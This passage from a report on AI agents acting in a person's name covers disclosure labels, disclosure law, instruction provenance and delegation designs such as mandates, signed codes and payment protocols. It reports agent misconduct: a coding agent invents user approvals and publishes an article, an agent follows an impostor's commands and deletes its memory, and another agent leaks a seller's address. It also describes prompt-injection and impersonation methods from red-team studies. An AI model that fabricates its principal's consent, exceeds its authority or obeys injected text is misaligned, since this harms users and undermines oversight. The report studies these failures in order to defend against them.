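| Lane | Who composed the words | Who sends the message | What the recipient sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Pant, sometimes by reworking an AI draft | Pant | No label |
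| Ragenie | Pant, by writing, dictating or reworking a draft | His agent | "I wrote this with my Ragenie" |
| Ragbot | His agent, under his instructions | His agent | "my Ragbot handled this one for me" |

He changed the wording in late August 2026 but kept the lanes. When he is unsure which lane applies, he uses the one with the weaker claim. He tried to write a version of the Ragenie label for messages he hadn't read, but every attempt contradicted itself.

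Pant also sees the exact text of every message before his agent sends it, so the Ragbot label understates his involvement. A recipient may assume that he never saw a message he had approved, though it would be worse to assume that he had approved a message he never saw. A program on his side blocks any message without a fresh record of checks on that exact text. This makes his labels more dependable than an instruction in a prompt would, but recipients still have to take his word for it.

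The lanes work partly because he assigns each whole message to one of them. LessWrong, a forum that bans unmarked AI text, labels passages instead. Its editor lets writers insert a visually distinct block with the model's name in the header, and lets an AI agent write directly into one. Text that a model wrote and a person revised belongs in a block, and so does a person's text that a model substantially rewrote. Light edits, code, and facts that a model helped find don't belong in one.

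Several users objected that their writing didn't divide this way. One said that good writing done jointly with AI almost never consists of separate human and AI blocks, and another proposed five categories, including "drafted by LLM, edited by human". The contributor who dictates his posts suggested that authors pick a point on a scale. A moderator replied that a label like "50% AI written" would defeat the purpose. A reader who reads "I was surprised by this" needs to know whether the author really was surprised, and can't learn that from a percentage for the whole post.

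I think most readers would agree that the moderator is right about percentages, but the objection to blocks also holds. Ruth might keep her agent's first sentence, rewrite the second and change the price in the third. No label that names a single author describes the resulting email. A label that records whether she adopted the email works better, because she either approved the final text or didn't, however it was written.

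Another LessWrong user suggested labelling the human-written sections instead, arguing that AI help will soon be normal and that people don't like reporting themselves. This would again require markers, which are hard to keep from the agent.

### Why senders leave labels off

Honest labels can lose the sender goodwill, as Zhu and Molnar's results would predict. OpenAI employees connected ChatGPT to Slack, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, says people "really don't like" it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help with a task, even one they would gladly do if the coworker asked (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is one executive's impression, but OpenAI's staff presumably like AI more than most people do. The dislike also makes sense, because a colleague who has software ask for a favour saves their own time while still asking for some of the recipient's.

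A sender who expects that reaction will be tempted to hide the agent, and product settings often make this easy. Conduit, which sells AI for answering customers' messages, has a sign-off that tells customers when AI wrote a reply. According to Conduit's *AI disclosure*, the feature is off until the business turns it on. Intercom offers businesses two ways to disclose its AI agent in email but lets them skip both, though it warns that this is risky. Intercom's introductory message is also off by default.

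Labels can fail through overuse too. If Ruth's agent writes 95% of her email, nearly everything the builder receives from her has the same footer, and he will soon stop seeing it. The few emails she writes herself are then marked only by a missing footer, and people are poor at noticing when something is missing. Slack suggests giving agents names and pictures that nobody would mistake for a person's, which are harder to overlook than a footer. Subtle designs don't always work. LessWrong first set its AI blocks in a different typeface, and one reader thought that only the paragraph with the model's name on it came from the model.

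To reduce the clutter, Conduit puts the sign-off on only the first of a run of AI messages. A reply from a member of staff ends the run, but a customer's reply doesn't. Suppose the AI answers a customer, the customer writes back, the AI answers again and then an employee steps in. Only the AI's first message has the sign-off, so the customer can't tell the AI's second message from the employee's unless something else identifies the employee. This is reasonable if customers only need to know that AI is somewhere in the conversation, but it wouldn't help Ruth's builder, who needs to know which sentences are hers.

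Meta's response to the Muse case addressed what sellers know but did little for buyers. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Meta's review found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb reviewed the activity with Meta and learned that his standing permission had covered a reply template containing his address. He says Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer. A clearer prompt might have stopped him from choosing "Allow Always", but if he had chosen it anyway, Usman would have received the same unlabelled messages.

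*Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting, reports that Usman thought he was talking to Robb throughout. Robb himself first wrote 24 hours later, explaining that Muse had taken control of his Marketplace account. His message came from the same account that had already sent a false "I'm here" and an apology he hadn't written. Labelling the earlier messages as Muse's would have made Robb's easier to believe.

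### What disclosure laws require

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rule. Article 50 requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set this duty to begin on 2 August 2026. The duty falls on the company that supplies the agent. Ruth, who uses the agent at home, has no such duty because the Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use.

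The article doesn't mention agents that write in their user's name, but its wording seems to fit an agent that converses with a builder by itself. It fits less well if the agent only drafts and Ruth reads and sends, since the builder is then dealing with her. The provider must give the notice clearly and no later than the first interaction, so one notice at the start of a thread may be enough, even if Ruth and her agent then take turns for a month. The builder would know that AI was involved but not whether Ruth or her agent had agreed to £6,400.

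The Act also requires providers to mark synthetic text so that software can detect it. Such a mark could help identify a long report, but a three-word reply has very little room for a hidden pattern.

American state laws are narrower. California's 2019 law forbids using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence their vote. It defines a bot as an automated account where a person is behind none, or almost none, of the activity, so it probably doesn't cover the most confusing case, an account that someone uses every day and shares with an agent.

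Utah's law, as amended in 2025, requires businesses that use generative AI in consumer transactions to disclose it when a customer clearly asks. People in regulated occupations must disclose it without being asked in some high-risk conversations. Maine requires businesses to give consumers a clear notice when they use AI in trade in a way that could make a reasonable consumer believe they are dealing with a human. Maine's law might also apply to a private seller like Robb if he lived there, depending on whether selling one used keyboard counts as trade.

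The state laws mostly protect customers from businesses. If Ruth and her builder were in Utah or Maine, these laws would require him to tell her about his AI in some circumstances, but they would not require her, as the customer, to tell him about her agent.

If an agent must say what it is when asked, the recipient also needs a way to check the answer. The Stanford proposal would require every autonomous AI to produce, on demand, a cryptographic token that identifies it as artificial and names the product. The builder could trust such a token, but "No, it's me, Ruth" on its own would be weak evidence that Ruth was replying, since an agent that ignored the rule could write that too.

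## How an agent recognises its principal's instructions

The recipient of a message may be another agent, possibly one working for the same person. Ruth's agent reads her chats, her mail, web pages and its own notes, and any of them could contain "Order the slates today." Whether the agent should order them depends on whether Ruth wrote that. Her builder faces the same question, but he knows her voice and can visit her house, while the agent has little evidence besides text.

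### One stream of text

A language model receives its input as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The developer's instructions, the user's request, pages a tool has fetched and the model's own earlier output all go into the same sequence. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens".

The software around the model puts *role tags* before and after each part of the text the model reads, to keep the parts distinct. The usual roles are system (the developer's standing instructions), user, assistant (the model's answers), reasoning (its working before an answer) and tool (whatever a tool returned). *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the convention that system text outranks user text, and that the model should take account of tool text but never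 obey it.

A request that Ruth types to her agent gets the user tag. An email that the agent fetches from her mailbox gets the tool tag, even if it appears to be from Ruth. If models always respected the tags, an agent could use information from a stranger's email but would never follow instructions in it. But the tags are only more tokens in the sequence, and a model has to learn from training how much weight to give them, whereas a mail server can be programmed to reject every invalid signature.

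### Measuring which speaker a model perceives

When an agent obeys an instruction hidden in a web page, it may have recognised that the text came from a tool and obeyed anyway, or it may have mistaken the text for the user's. The output looks the same in both cases, so Ye and colleagues examined the numbers a model computes internally for each token.

The researchers wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of the five role tags. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to identify the tag around a token from the model's internal numbers. Because the passages were identical, the probe had to learn the tags' effect on the model rather than differences in style, such as users asking more questions or reasoning sounding tentative. For any new text, the probe gives a probability for each role.

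The first test of the probe used a short conversation about gardening and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The table shows how strongly the model's reasoning registered as reasoning under three sets of tags.

| Tags on the conversation | Average probability of the "reasoning" role |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

The probe had learned to detect tags, but removing or replacing them made almost no difference. Text that sounded like reasoning produced the same internal pattern as a reasoning tag.

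In a second test, closer to Ruth's situation, Ye and colleagues tagged users' messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. In four models, the text still registered as the user's with 76–88% probability, and as a tool's with at most 20%.

These readings also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 trials, an agent summarising a web page encountered a hidden command to send a private file elsewhere. The command stayed the same, but the text around it varied, and some versions stated that it came from the user. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as the user's and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. Other attacks imitated the model's own reasoning. Rewording them to remove its characteristic style while keeping the argument cut their success rate from 61% to 10%.

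Text could fool one of these models just by sounding like a user or stating that it came from one, whereas an impostor would have to sound like Ruth in particular to fool her sister.

The four models that Ye and colleagues probed have 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may keep better track of tags. Newer commercial models resist most known attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that arrived directly in the chat, and on an average of 3.77% of those hidden in content that an agent processes. If each hidden attack independently had a 3.77% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have about a 54% chance of succeeding at least once.

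Ye and colleagues think models resist attacks mainly by recognising familiar ones, rather than by tracking who is speaking. If they are right, this will do little to help models resist an instruction like "Order the slates today", which doesn't look like an attack.

The sender's name isn't enough for an agent to recognise its principal's instructions either. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that a model can mistake text in the body of a message for a trusted field such as the sender.

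### A changed name in a new channel

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested how agents identify people in a live setting. They ran several agents on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal agents. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, memory that lasted between conversations and access to the chat service Discord. Each also had an owner, its principal in this report's terms. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. They were looking for possible failures, so the study doesn't show how common these are.

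A researcher named Chris had an agent called Ash. Another person kept asking Ash for sensitive information about other users until it refused to deal with them. That person then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again, because Discord gives every account a permanent number and the person's number was the same as before.

The impostor then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where Ash accepted them as its owner. On their instructions, Ash began preparing to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and reassigned administrative access.

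The account number still belonged to the wrong person, but Ash, the agent, couldn't see the earlier conversation from the new channel and relied on the name and tone. Several researchers had tried to impersonate owners and failed before somebody found this method. An agent's refusals in one channel may therefore be poor evidence of what it will do in the next.

### Asking the suspect account

Two more agents in the study, Doug and Mira, belonged to Andy. A researcher named Gabriele emailed them from his own address, claiming to be Andy and saying an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the story.

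However, their check was poor. They asked on Discord, got a reply from Andy's account that he was still their creator, and took this as proof. An impostor in control of the account would have replied in much the same way, so the reply proved almost nothing. Doug and Mira also treated each other's agreement as confirmation, although both were relying on the same account.

Gabriele offered other proof, such as a photograph or answers to personal questions. Doug replied, "You're offering authentication methods you control." The objection was reasonable, but if the story was true, it applied equally to the Discord account. It also meant that an owner who really had lost his accounts would have had no way to convince his own agents. Andy could have prevented this by giving them, in advance, a way to reach him that didn't depend on either account.

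### Approvals that the agent wrote itself

Sometimes an agent attributes its own words to its principal, even with no outsider involved. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes a case from January 2026 involving Anthropic's coding agent. Gareth Dwyer, a programmer, had turned off its permission prompts and asked it to preview an article and list the five worst errors. It found five typos, wrote that they were all intentional, added "Please deploy", and published the article with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked what had happened, it answered, "Ha, no that was your message!"

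In his second example, Claude Code asked whether it should repeat an unfinished flight search. It then replied on his behalf that the results were enough and that he would check the missing routes himself.

Dwyer easily undid the damage, but other users have described riskier cases. Dwyer's follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (April 2026), includes one in which Claude wrote an instruction to tear down an H100, an expensive AI processor, and then attributed the instruction to the user. *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a post on LessWrong, describes the same behaviour while Claude Code was monitoring training runs unattended. Between checks, it wrote itself messages labelled as coming from a human, and sometimes changed how it monitored the runs as a result.

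Dwyer blamed the *harness*, the software around the model that assembles the stream of text and adds the tags. If the harness had mistakenly put a user tag on Claude's own words, Claude was reading the tag correctly when it said "that was your message". He became less sure after publishing the follow-up, because readers had seen similar behaviour in other interfaces and other companies' models. It seemed to happen more in conversations approaching the maximum length the model could handle.

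The fault may instead lie in the model. Language models learn from text that contains both sides of conversations, so they can write the user's lines as well as their own. The tags normally prevent this, but a model that runs past the end of its own turn may go on to write the user's reply. One LessWrong commenter worried about a more troubling case, in which a model invents permission because this removes the conflict between obeying the user and taking a shortcut. Invented approvals would then appear when the agent most needed approval. The commenter gave no evidence that this had happened.

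Both faults could contribute to the same error. A model might write a sentence in the user's voice and later mistake it for the user's because of how it sounds. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that models can misread text this way, but they didn't test Claude or approvals that a model had written for itself, so the connection is only plausible. The raw text sent to the model, including tags, would help settle individual cases. A user tag on the invented sentence would point to the harness, and an assistant tag to the model.

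The later reports show that the fault recurs and has affected at least two versions of Claude, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but they don't establish its cause. They also show that an agent's own account of who said something is poor evidence. Claude contradicted Dwyer, but it agreed at once with a LessWrong commenter who objected that they hadn't typed an approval.

*Agents of Chaos* describes a similar confusion. An agent called Flux saw its own earlier Discord posts, marked with its own account number, and concluded that a second copy of itself had written them. It began posting its source code publicly so that the two copies could compare code. The confusion lasted about six minutes.

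Dwyer's typos would have stayed unpublished if the harness had run the deploy command only after registering a keypress from him.

### How one agent's post becomes another's order

Dwyer's agent mistook its own words for his within a single conversation. When a person has two agents, one can mistake the other's words for the person's even if neither model is at fault. Suppose one of Ruth's agents handles her correspondence and can post from her chat account. Another buys materials, and she has told it to follow the instructions she posts in a channel about the roof.

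1. A supplier emails Ruth to offer slates at £2,500 if she orders today.
2. The correspondence agent, which she has told to keep the job moving, posts from her account: "Order the slates today."
3. The purchasing agent reads the post as Ruth's instruction and orders them.
4. It writes "Ruth ordered the slates" in its memory and posts "Slates ordered, as you asked."
5. The correspondence agent reads that post and emails the builder that Ruth has approved the slates.

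Each agent has done roughly what Ruth told it to do, and nobody has broken into anything. But there are now three records of her decision: the chat post, the memory entry and the email to the builder. If either agent later checks whether she approved the slates, it will find that all three agree, because they all come from the same sentence, which Ruth has never seen.

The information about who wrote that sentence disappears in stages.

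| Where the message is | What could show its origin there | What the next reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Chat service | The correspondence agent's token, if it used one | Ruth's name and account number, and the text |
| Purchasing agent's input | Ruth's name and account number, and the text | A conclusion that Ruth gave an order |
| Purchasing agent's memory | The sentence "Ruth ordered the slates" | The same sentence, now apparently a settled fact |

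The first loss matters most. A delegation token that identifies both Ruth and the agent acting for her would let the chat service show the purchasing agent who actually posted. But the service has to pass that information on, and many tools return only a name and some text. If the correspondence agent posted through Ruth's own chat app, there was no such token.

Role tags don't help at the second stage. The post reaches the purchasing agent through a chat tool, so by convention the agent should treat it as information, not as an instruction. But Ruth has told the agent to take orders from that channel, so it now has to obey some tool text and can no longer use the tag to identify which.

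An agent that saves someone else's instructions to memory can keep mistaking them for its principal's. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to save a link to a shared document of rules, which the researcher could still edit. Later edits changed what Ash did, and it removed people from the Discord server because the document listed them as banned. When other agents asked about the rules, Ash sent them the link. Although the link was in Ash's own memory, whoever had last edited the document controlled the rules.

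Agents can also continue this kind of exchange for days without their principals. When a researcher told Ash and Flux to keep responding to each other's posts, they did so for at least nine days and started a joint project that nobody had requested.

### Account numbers

The simplest protection against a changed name is to compare account numbers. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's number in the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent has it in every new channel.

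The number should also be stored where the agent can't edit it. The impostor got Ash to rewrite its own instruction files. It is safer still for ordinary software to compare the numbers and pass the result to the model, because a friendly tone can't affect that comparison.

Checking account numbers stops strangers from using Ruth's name to impersonate her, but it can't break the loop over the slates, because that post did come from her account.

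### A code on every message

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a system that authenticates each message to an agent, and not just the account. Ruth's device shares a secret key K with a *gateway*, a program on a separate computer that the agent can't log in to. For each message she sends, the device computes a keyed code over five fields:

code = HMAC(K, [user ID, session ID, SHA-256(message), nonce, time])

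The gateway then decides what the agent may do.

1. It checks that the time in the message is within the permitted window, normally 300 seconds.
2. It recomputes the code and compares the two.
3. It rejects the message if it has seen the nonce before, which prevents replay.
4. If everything passes, it records this as the session's *active message* and Ruth as the active user. Nobody else can send messages into a session that began with hers.
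5. Whenever the agent wants to use a tool, it has to quote the active message's ID. The gateway looks up what Ruth may do with that tool and allows or denies the call before anything happens.

A stranger's text may still deceive the model, but it can't change whose permissions the gateway applies. Kodathala tested 15 models on scenarios adapted from *Agents of Chaos*. Excluding one model that ran only half the scenarios, the models refused between 38% and 100% of them on their own. With the gateway, no dangerous call got through.

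Kodathala acknowledges that this last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the gateway's rules denied those tools to everyone except the owner. Kodathala also tested two sets of rules on nine cases reconstructed from the study, which shows more clearly what the codes add. Rules based only on what the agent was trying to do blocked four cases, while the full system blocked all nine. The other five involved impersonation, where the action would have been fine if the owner had requested it.

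In Ruth's case, the correspondence agent's post has no valid code, so it can't become the active message. But suppose that two minutes earlier Ruth sent the purchasing agent a genuine message asking what the guttering had cost, and that message is still active. The purchasing agent reads the post about slates, calls its ordering tool and quotes the ID of the guttering message. The gateway confirms that Ruth is the active user and may order slates, so it allows the order.

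Kodathala states that the identity check doesn't constrain injected text that takes effect under the active user's authority. The gateway has verified that Ruth said something recently, but not that she asked for slates. Rules about payees can reduce the damage, but in a test with simulated banking tasks, a list of known payees also blocked a legitimate first payment to somebody new. To verify the order itself, the code would have to cover the item and the price, as a bank's linked code covers the payee and the amount.

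Anything that holds the key can also produce a valid code. If the key is on a laptop that the correspondence agent operates, the agent can sign "Order the slates today" itself, and the gateway will record the order as Ruth's. Kodathala assumes that the keys stay secret. The gateway also holds the keys, so it could forge Ruth's codes, as the builder could with a shared secret.

An agent can also bypass the gateway. In tests with two agent programs that still had their built-in tools, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never consulted the gateway. Kodathala's strongest remedy is to keep passwords and other credentials for sensitive services on the gateway, where the built-in tools can't reach them.

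### Relayed approvals and quoted instructions

Model developers also publish rules about whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains the central idea, the *chain of command*. Instructions can come from OpenAI, an application's developer or its user. Each instruction has a level of authority, and the model should use these levels to resolve conflicts.

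OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgment where instructions don't address a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version updates the chain of command and adds a subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

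Using context makes an agent more helpful, but it can also mislead the agent, as the loop over the slates shows. The purchasing agent's context includes its memory that "Ruth ordered the slates" and every message that the correspondence agent has posted in her name. As the correspondence agent writes more messages as Ruth, more of the context that the purchasing agent uses to infer her wishes comes from another agent.

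It therefore helps to separate evidence of what Ruth wants from permission to act. The post in the roof channel is some evidence that she wants slates. It would justify checking the price and preparing an order, but not spending £2,500 of her money.

The same goes for an approval that one agent passes on to another. If the correspondence agent tells the purchasing agent "Ruth has approved this", that is a report, which may be true or false. It can't give the purchasing agent a permission that the correspondence agent had no power to grant. For an order as large as the slates, the purchasing agent should ask Ruth through a channel where the correspondence agent can't reply for her.

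A model has to identify an instruction's source correctly before it can rank the instruction, so a chain of command is not enough on its own. If the model mistakes a tool's text for the user's, it will give that text the user's authority even while following the chain of command exactly.

An agent can mistake quoted text for an instruction even when every tag is correct. Suppose Ruth pastes a supplier's email into her chat with the purchasing agent and asks, "What do you make of this?" The email ends with "Please confirm payment today." The whole message has the user tag because Ruth sent it, but only the question is hers. If she had written "Do what they ask" under the email, she would have adopted the supplier's request, and the agent could treat it as her instruction.

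## Designing delegation so that some statements stay the principal's own

Ruth can avoid many of these mix-ups by deciding, before her agent sends anything, which credentials to give it, which statements to make herself, and what to tell people like her builder. Some American bank customers have skipped all of these decisions, and their banks can't tell who is using the accounts.

### Agents with the customer's password

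Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 22 October that large US banks were finding outside AI agents in customers' accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent a username and password. Most banks forbid this, but the agent's login looks like the customer's. Many banks couldn't tell whether the customer had asked for what the agent was doing. One executive also struggled to distinguish an agent the customer had authorised from one the customer hadn't.

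Most of the sources were anonymous and gave no figures, so it is unclear how common this is. Morgan Stanley, which has begun blocking outside agents, said it had not seen any "rogue" ones. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026), Mills said that in many cases customers had given their login details to an agent the bank hadn't vetted.

These customers may have been happy with their agents, but nobody had told the bank, so it couldn't set a lower limit for the agent, record its actions separately, or block it without locking out the customer. The bank can do all of this if the agent has its own credentials. Most banks now allow agents read-only access or are moving towards it. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, the brokerage Robinhood offers accounts for agents with isolated funds, limits and a kill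 switch, though the customer bears the risk.

An agent with read-only access can still pass some identity checks meant for its principal. If a call centre identifies Ruth by asking about her last payment, an agent that can read her bank statement knows the answer. This could matter because some banks have already noticed agents contacting their call centres.

A separate credential does little good if the agent can still use the password. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, warns that agents operating a browser bypass the controls built into programming interfaces. Ruth should therefore also delete her bank password from any browser the agent operates.

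### How a mandate works

A credential of its own identifies the agent, but a shop or bank also needs to know what Ruth has allowed it to do. She can state this in a mandate. In January 2025, South, Marro and colleagues proposed an early version for AI agents in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. It works like this:

1. Ruth logs in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for people to other sites. The provider issues a token that identifies her.
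2. She registers her agent with the provider. The agent gets a token of its own, which can also describe its abilities and limitations.
3. She signs a third token, the *delegation token*. It refers to the other two and contains the agent's limits, an expiry time and an address where services can check whether she has cancelled it.
4. The agent presents the tokens to a service.
5. The service checks that the tokens are genuine and belong together, that the delegation is still in force, and that it covers the request.

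The service can then identify the agent as an AI, the person it acts for, and what that person has permitted. Ruth signs this token herself, unlike the one in the token exchange used for labelling, which the login server signs. Her signature is therefore evidence that she granted the permission. But if an agent can use her signing key, it can also grant itself permission in her name.

Ruth would naturally describe the limits in plain language, such as "Handle the roofing supplies, but ask me about anything expensive." South and colleagues consider such instructions too ambiguous to enforce. They suggest having a language model translate them into precise rules, which the user reviews and ordinary software applies. Ruth might then see "Orders up to £500 from this supplier" and correct the figure. How reliably models can translate such instructions remains to be tested, and Ruth could approve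 a wrong rule without noticing.

Software can easily check an order against a £500 limit, but it can't reliably tell whether a friendly email commits Ruth to something. A permission to "send email to the builder" covers both "What time suits you?" and "Yes, £9,000 is fine." If Ruth wants software to limit what the agent can promise someone, she needs to make the agent use a form with a price field for promises, or stop the agent from writing to that person at all.

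### Separate flags for permission and approval

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, develops the mandate in more detail. It is a design, without a full implementation or any measurements. Suppose Ruth uses it to let her agent order materials on a supplier's website. Her mandate might contain the following:

| Part of the mandate | Ruth's entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | A hash of the public key that it uses with this supplier |
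| Protection of the key | At least level 2, which means secure hardware |
| Services | The supplier's website |
| Permitted actions | Orders up to £3,000 |
| Actions that need her approval each time | Orders over £500 |
| Passing tasks to other agents | Not allowed |
| Expiry | 18 December 2026 |

Ruth signs a hash of the mandate with her passkey. The authenticator, a program separate from the agent, holds the agent's key and checks each request against the mandate before signing. The software that runs the agent supplies the website's address, so hidden text can't trick the model into signing for a fake site.

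Each signature covers the two flags mentioned earlier, for acting within the mandate and for a human's approval of the specific action. Three orders show the difference:

| Order | Within the mandate | Approved by a human | What the supplier can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battens for £320 | Yes | No | Ruth authorised orders like this and may not have seen it |
| Slates for £2,500 | Yes | Yes | Ruth approved this exact order |
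| A hoist for £3,400 | No | Either | It should refuse the order |

For the slates, the authenticator sends a summary of the order to Ruth's phone, and she approves it with her passkey. The agent can't reuse that approval for another order. The supplier must reject anything the mandate doesn't permit, so her approval alone wouldn't be enough for the £3,400 hoist. She would have to sign a new mandate first.

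The supplier's website makes its checks in a fixed order:

1. The agent's credential exists and Ruth hasn't cancelled it.
2. The signed website address is the supplier's own.
3. The random challenge is fresh and nobody has used it before.
4. The signature is valid.
5. The counter has gone up since the last signature. If it hasn't, somebody may have copied the key, and the website cancels the credential.
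6. The mandate is the one Ruth registered and hasn't expired.
7. The mandate permits the order, and the agent's key has enough protection.
8. For an order over £500, Ruth's approval is attached and matches the details.

A human reader would never go through such a list, and Ganesan wrote it for software services. Ruth's builder would benefit only if his mail program ran the checks and showed the two flags in words he understood.

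### Cancelling a mandate

The agent has its own credential with each service, so Ruth can cancel that credential without changing her own login. Ganesan's design also cancels credentials automatically when a mandate expires, when the authenticator fails a security check, or when its record of actions has a gap. Identity providers can alert other services to a cancellation so that it takes effect there too.

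The alerts may not reach everyone in time. South calls revocation "largely unsolved" in systems where one agent can pass part of its authority to another without contacting the issuer. If Ruth cancels the first agent's permission, services further down the chain may not receive the cancellation. The white paper suggests limiting how many times a permission can be used, as well as how long it lasts. If a mandate allows only five orders of up to £500, the agent can spend no more than £2,500 before the cancellation arrives.

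Cancelling a mandate also doesn't withdraw what the agent has already said. If the agent has sent the builder an order, Ruth has to tell him herself that she doesn't stand by it.

### Purchases made in the person's absence

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies mandates to shopping. Google released the current version, 0.2, as it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, according to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) dates the donation to 28 April. A FIDO Alliance working group now aims to set clear boundaries between user-initiated and agent-initiated actions.

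The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, already distinguishes purchases with the human present from those without:

| | Human present | Human not present |
|---|---|---|
| What Ruth approves | The finished order | Limits on goods, shops and prices |
| Who signs the finished order | Ruth | The agent, with its own key |
| What the shop checks | That Ruth signed this order | That the agent's order fits the limits Ruth signed |
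| What this is evidence of | Adoption | Authorisation |

In both cases the agent fills in the details, but Ruth approves them on a screen that must run ordinary software instead of a language model. The screen signs the same details it shows her, so the agent can't describe one order and submit another. A shop that is unsure whether an order fits her limits can ask her to approve it in person.

According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the key that signs for the user can belong to the company that provides the agent. The sample mandate, for one pair of gold trainers within the next hour, is signed with such a key. The shop then has the company's assurance that Ruth approved the purchase. This is similar to GitHub signing merges with its own key. That may be enough for trainers, but a shop that needs Ruth's own signature should check whose key it is.

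AP2 can also set a total budget. Without one, an agent that needs Ruth's approval only for orders above £500 could buy £2,500 of slates in five £500 orders and never ask her. A budget of £1,000 would stop it after the second order, provided that whoever checks the payments keeps a running total.

Banks and shops have good reasons to develop this further. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, is working on a way to show the parties to a card payment what the customer authorised an agent to do. This is easier for payments than for messages like "Yep, I'm here!", because a price, a payee and a list of goods fit into fields.

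### Choosing which statements to reserve

Besides limiting what the agent may do, Ruth needs a list of statements that only she may make. Hers might include:

- Claims about herself that she is best placed to know, such as "I'm at home" or "I've read the part about the scaffolding".
- Commitments that are expensive or hard to undo.
- Apologies, condolences and other messages that people value because she took the time.
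- Changes to the arrangement itself, such as a new phone number, new bank details or a higher limit for the agent.

Without the last item, the agent could get around all the others by writing, "From now on, my agent can agree to anything under £20,000." In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe their company's payment system, in which an agent works alone until a transaction involves a new payee, a changed destination, a higher value or an irreversible form of payment. A person must then approve that exact transaction.

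The builder has to be able to recognise a reserved statement. He can easily apply "any price over £500", but "anything important" is no use to him because he and Ruth may disagree about what is important. The list of reserved statements should also be short. If it covers half of what Ruth's agent sends, she'll soon approve things without reading them, as Anthropic's testers did.

People can reasonably make different lists of statements to reserve for themselves. Someone who writes through an agent because of a disability may want to reserve very little, or to reserve the decision and leave all the wording to the agent. They need a convenient way to adopt a statement, such as a spoken yes on a phone that the agent doesn't operate.

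### Reserving a marker by rule

The developers of Linux reserve one marker for humans by rule, with no technical barrier to enforce it. Each change to the kernel, the core of the operating system, ends with a "Signed-off-by" line that names the contributor and certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* contains the rule "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags." A human has to review all AI-generated code, add the line and take full responsibility. An assistant that finds and fixes a bug must also leave sending the report to the person.

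In this report's terms, the sign-off is a marker of adoption, and the contributor need not have written the code. The project also has an "Assisted-by" label for changes made with AI help. Contributors originally had to name the model too. In July, Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, shortened the label to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that the model names were free advertising for software companies and gave readers little useful information.

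An agent can add the sign-off because it is a line of text, which Git can insert automatically when the agent saves a change. An agent's sign-off in its user's name looks identical to the user's own, so maintainers can't find violations just by looking for odd signatures. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the developer Sasha Levin promised to put the policy in writing but did not commit to enforcing it.

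The rule is still useful because it establishes what the sign-off line means. A contributor who lets an agent sign can't claim later that the sign-off was only a formality. Maintainers can question contributors about their code and refuse to work with those who can't explain it. Ruth's builder has similar leverage over her if he expects to work for her again. The rule would help Usman much less, because he was buying one keyboard from a stranger, and it would not protect anyone against an outsider who has taken over the agent.

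### A device the agent never touches

Ruth needs something stronger than a rule for her high-stakes statements, and one device is enough to start with. The device should be able to show or read out what she is approving, as a basic phone, a bank's card reader or a security key with a screen can.

A phone is the most flexible choice, but many people want their agent on the phone they carry. In that case, Ruth could keep an old phone at home for confirmations, with its accounts and messages separate from her computer's. She shouldn't install the agent on it, even temporarily. She should also avoid using it for routine logins, so that a request there is unusual enough to get her attention.

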